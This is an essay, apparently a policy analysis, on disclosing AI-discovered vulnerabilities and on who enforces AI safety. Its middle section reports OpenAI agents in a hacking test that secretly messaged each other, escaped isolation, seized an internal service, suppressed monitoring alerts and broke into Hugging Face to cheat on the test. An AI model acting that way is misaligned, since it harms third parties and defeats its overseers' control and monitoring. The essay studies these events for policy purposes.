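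CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why nobody needed to panic. The standards treat data in blocks of size n, and use k blocks at once. For a fixed k, the cost of the attack grows roughly as

n^(c × log n)

where c depends on k. This grows much more slowly than the exponential cost that cryptographers had hoped for. But the standards keep n at 256 and get extra security by raising k, which makes c larger. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8, so the cost at n = 256 is 2^(64c). CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, which in this simplified formula means that c is above 15. The best earlier attacks are far cheaper than that, and they are hopeless too.

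The same formula shows why the panel expects trouble later. If somebody found a way to reduce c to 2, the work required would fall to 2^128, about the minimum cryptographers consider safe. CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements soon but did not know whether they would ever threaten the standards themselves.

Publication will help whoever makes those improvements, including hostile governments. It was still the right choice, because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack, while changing the world's encryption takes years and has to start early. Defenders also learned what they could switch to. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, a slower alternative, and CIRG urged standards bodies to approve a wider range of designs. CIRG also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how hard they had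 tried to break them. A list of failed attacks is among the safest things a company can publish, and it would be very useful to designers choosing a code.

Other findings have stayed secret. Otto notes that two days before Anthropic's release, the *Guardian* reported that AI companies were withholding discoveries that might undermine the security of the whole internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency has since said that there are unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, separate from Anthropic's papers. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography.

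If those discoveries are as serious as the warnings suggest, withholding them makes sense. A working attack on today's encryption might spread within days, and replacing the encryption will take years. The officials and companies have disclosed the danger and how to respond to it, but not the method. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how serious the danger is, and must trust the people who know the method. Attackers have also learned that there is a method to find.

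The cryptography announcements of 3 December prompted Raschka to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. His figures suggest that a weakness found by a company's model won't stay secret for long, because an open model of similar ability may exist within a year or so, even allowing for the time the company kept its own model private. Rediscovery might take longer, since it also depends on how much computing somebody uses and whether experts guide the search. But nobody should count on the weakness staying secret until the migration is finished.

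### Between publishing and hiding

Most of the developers in these cases chose something between full publication and silence. Their compromises differ in how many people can look for flaws and in what becomes public.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can look for flaws | What spreads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | Selected partners first, then everyone | Everything, slightly later | The delay may be shorter than the repair |
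| Vetted access | Project Glasswing | People whom the company approves | The use of the model, but not its weights | Small teams may be left out |
| Reduced release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Everyone | Weights with some skills missing | Much of the skill remains |
| Disclosure to a regulator | Reports on internal models under SB 53 | A few officials | Very little, unless it leaks | The officials may not be able to fix anything |

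A delay helps only if people use it to make repairs and it lasts until the repairs are done. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used its two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. That was reasonable, but the safeguards turned out to be weak, and two weeks is far too short for defenders to fix thousands of flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's two weeks were enough for the lattice papers because experts only had to assess the attack before it became public.

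Vetted access gave defenders about five months, the best result of the four, but the backlog of unfixed flaws suggests that they could not use all of it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai objects to leaving such tools with a few companies. Baptista and Chen report that it argued smaller security teams and open-source developers need them too. This is a good point, because the volunteers who maintain widely used free software have the longest backlog. A company could address it by approving more of these volunteers and helping them with the fixes, without releasing the weights to everyone.

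Vetting also works only as long as every capable developer does it. Glasswing's head start ended when one competitor released its own weights, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

Telling only a regulator spreads information the least, and it suits information that would help an attacker and that the public cannot act on, such as how a company protects its weights. It works badly for a flaw in someone else's software, because the regulator does not maintain the program. It is also a poor way to test a company's claims about its own safety, because public disclosure lets independent critics examine those claims and gives malicious readers little to copy.

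A developer can disclose different parts of what it knows at different times and to different people. It can immediately publish that a danger exists and how serious it is, give the details to the people who can fix it, and release the method once the fix has reached most users. That might take a week for a browser but ten years for the encryption that protects the internet, and by then an open model may well have found the method independently.

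## Who acts on what is seen?

Anyone who finds a flaw in Firefox can tell Mozilla, which employs people to fix it and would be embarrassed not to. Nobody has the job of fixing a careless AI project. The company running it may prefer to continue, and most outsiders who want it to stop cannot force it to.

### The enforcement objection

A reader of the Brin interview that Futurismic reprinted wrote that reciprocal accountability "sounds great" until somebody asks who enforces it. The reader disliked all the possible answers. If people enforce the rules only on themselves, the result is anarchy. If an organised minority enforces them on everyone, there is rule of law until the minority becomes corrupt, and then dictatorship. If everybody is supposed to act against each offender, sensible people wait for someone else to go first, and the rest become a mob.

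AI companies have the same reason to wait. Suppose stopping a careless rival would save each of ten companies $30 million in damage, but the company that acted first would lose $50 million to legal costs and retaliation. The ten would gain $250 million overall, but the one that acted first would end up $20 million worse off. A public prosecutor can act first because taxpayers cover the cost.

Brin wants the state, including its prosecutors, to enforce the rules while the public watches it. Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib after the PRISM surveillance programme came to light in 2013, interpreted Brin as arguing that liberty needs an accountable state rather than a weak one. In a 2010 exchange published by the Libertarian Futurist Society, Brin asked how citizens could enforce privacy laws on a government they could not watch.

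Publicity is a better remedy for a corrupt enforcer than for an indifferent public. McCluskey, in *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, gives the example of campaign contributions that politicians reward with sugar import quotas. Publicity does not end the practice, because the people who pay more for sugar do not lose enough to change their votes. An AI catastrophe would harm voters far more than sugar quotas do, but they may still care less about a risk they cannot see than about this year's prices.

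### When disclosure rules change behaviour

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international disclosure policies, including rules on company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. It found that such policies often failed or backfired because the information was incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

According to the Transparency Policy Project, a transparency policy works when people learn something new and change what they buy or how they vote, and companies or politicians then change their own behaviour to win those people back. This is likely only if the new information becomes part of decisions people already make every day.

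*What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil 2009) begins with the hygiene grades that restaurants in Los Angeles County display after inspection. A diner can read the grade in a second, cares a lot about it and can eat elsewhere if it is poor.

An AI company's risk report is much harder to use, partly because it may run to 186 pages. Another reason is that a diner who walks away protects herself from food poisoning, while a customer who leaves an AI company is no safer from its experiments. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers or the products they used, so they had no selfish reason to cancel their subscriptions. Information about this kind of danger has to reach a court, a regulator or somebody else who can protect third parties such as Hugging Face.

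### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face to look for help cheating on the test. People at OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May. The leaders who handled the later security incidents did not realise what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test, including the agents' message board. The on-call responders advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded and crashed an internal software service, responders discovered that agents had taken control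 of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the holes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back online the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the internal team first noticed their activity.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. KQED reports that the company had counted more than 17,000 automated actions and recognised them as the work of AI agents, but did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

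California's complaint interprets OpenAI as claiming that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says instead that the company's own alarm on 19 July started the investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of those credentials. Either way, OpenAI needed the victim's records to be sure what its agents had done.

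The next table shows what each later step depended on.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its agents were responsible | Voluntary disclosure |
| 23 to 25 July | OpenAI shuts down the model mainly responsible | The company's own decision |
| Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar break-outs | Voluntary disclosure, probably prompted by OpenAI's |
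| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | The company's own decision |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their findings | OpenAI's invitation to METR |
| By 16 November | OpenAI tells California's attorney general that it has lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | A state investigation |
| 16 November | California sues | Legal power |

SB 53 played no part in the early steps. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the public might have known only that unidentified agents had attacked Hugging Face.

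#### What METR could and could not ask

Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and then to supply a fuller set after they pointed out gaps. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible.

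OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It could also remove anything from the report that was not already public. METR could therefore establish a good deal about what the agents did, but not whether the company would prevent it from happening again. The investigators also worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this influenced some of their wording and redactions, but stood by their conclusions. Investigators who depend on invitations, unlike prosecutors with subpoenas, will always have this worry.

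#### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that, besides the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune (2026) adds that smaller training runs and tests continued.

The most relevant change concerns who has to act on an alarm. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If the staff who receive a serious alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test continued unless somebody decided to stop it.

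OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, staff could have taken an hour to notice the alert and decide what to do, and still had more than 23 hours to act. But OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch a different one.

#### What the lawsuit adds

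*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on California's unfair-competition law and on public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Giving up profits might hurt a large company, which could easily absorb SB 53's $1 million fine.

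In the complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and tightened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out matters even if California wins. Bonta's case draws partly on what OpenAI has published, including its discovery that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. A rival that searched less thoroughly, or kept its findings to itself, would have given him less to use. If disclosure mainly leads to lawsuits, other companies may keep quiet. The best remedy is to require all of them to report such incidents, so that staying silent is also a legal risk.

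OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its AI law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it did so because the July attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

OpenAI stopped work after an attack, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a delay without one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, he said the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

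The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly an hour and a half per day of delay. A small effect is unsurprising when competitors keep working and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research.

Two or three days is a small gain if the purpose is to give legislators time. It may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own model, because staff get six more weeks to secure it before training starts. How worthwhile depends on how they use those weeks, which outsiders cannot yet see.

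The delay shows that a leading company can slow down voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that scrutiny can make one do so. METR had published its estimate of Anthropic's accelerating progress 25 days earlier, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and nothing public shows that METR's work did. Anthropic could also reverse the decision at any time.

### The powers on offer

On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause sent the Senate a letter asking for enforceable safety standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The coalition argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding rules.

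*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ in what else they allow. The table compares them with the powers and promises that already exist or that governments have proposed. The last column is a rough judgement.

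| Measure | What it could stop | When | Would it have reached the July attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Models that the regulator finds dangerous. It sets no binding safety standards. | After Congress passes it | Perhaps, if the regulator examined internal models |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model without approval | After Congress passes it | Approval before release would not have been enough, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model |
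| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond limits the government sets | Most measures 18 months after passage | Possibly. Government evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed, and developers would be liable for what their models do to third parties. |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Under way | Only afterwards |
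| Paris Call | Nothing by force. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. | Signed on 9 November, with no deadlines | Only by spreading the warning |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet. It would cover human oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. | Britain will seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027 | No |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem at OpenAI, because evaluators who work inside a company can see tests that the public never hears about. It is also the slowest to start, and at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, 18 months would bring about as much progress as 34 months did before October 2025.

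The FTC can already act. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later in October, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that it had also demanded testimony. Subpoenas can uncover information a company would rather not publish. But the FTC's case is easiest when a company has broken a promise, so a company that promises little has less to fear, much as it does under SB 53.

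The White House has set the nearest deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors add scrutiny, but their effect will depend on whether anyone must act on what they find.

### The case against giving governments these powers

Companies could capture the regulator, as Hibbard expected in 2016. They are already helping to write the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

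A strict law can also benefit a large company if its smaller rivals find compliance more of a burden. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 4 percent for one with $500 million. OpenAI may sincerely want California to toughen its law and also benefit from this difference. A revenue threshold like SB 53's protects the smallest companies from the burden.

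The objection with the most evidence is delay. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Meanwhile, the FRONTIER Act has changed considerably. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) described uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Each round of bargaining may improve a bill, but companies keep training models in the meantime.

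A regulator would also take time to examine each model, which would delay useful ones. Software maintainers with a backlog of flaws might wait months for a model that could help them. These delays have to be weighed against the harm that a block prevents.

Finally, those who stay outside the rules gain an advantage over those who accept them. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. A signatory that reports a serious incident shows its competitors what went wrong, and those outside the agreement can learn from the report without promising anything in return.

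This objection is much stronger against some rules than others. A rule that makes companies seal off their hacking tests is a small burden on them and hardly helps a foreign competitor. A rule that holds back finished models for months could send customers to Chinese open-weight models, which are only a few months behind. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would be the most vulnerable to this objection, since Congress cannot limit growth in China.

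Prime Minister Andy Burnham's Manchester Compact is an attempt to get round this by bringing the G20 governments in together. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That protects British companies from being the only ones under strict rules, but Britain's own law may have to wait for the slowest G20 government.
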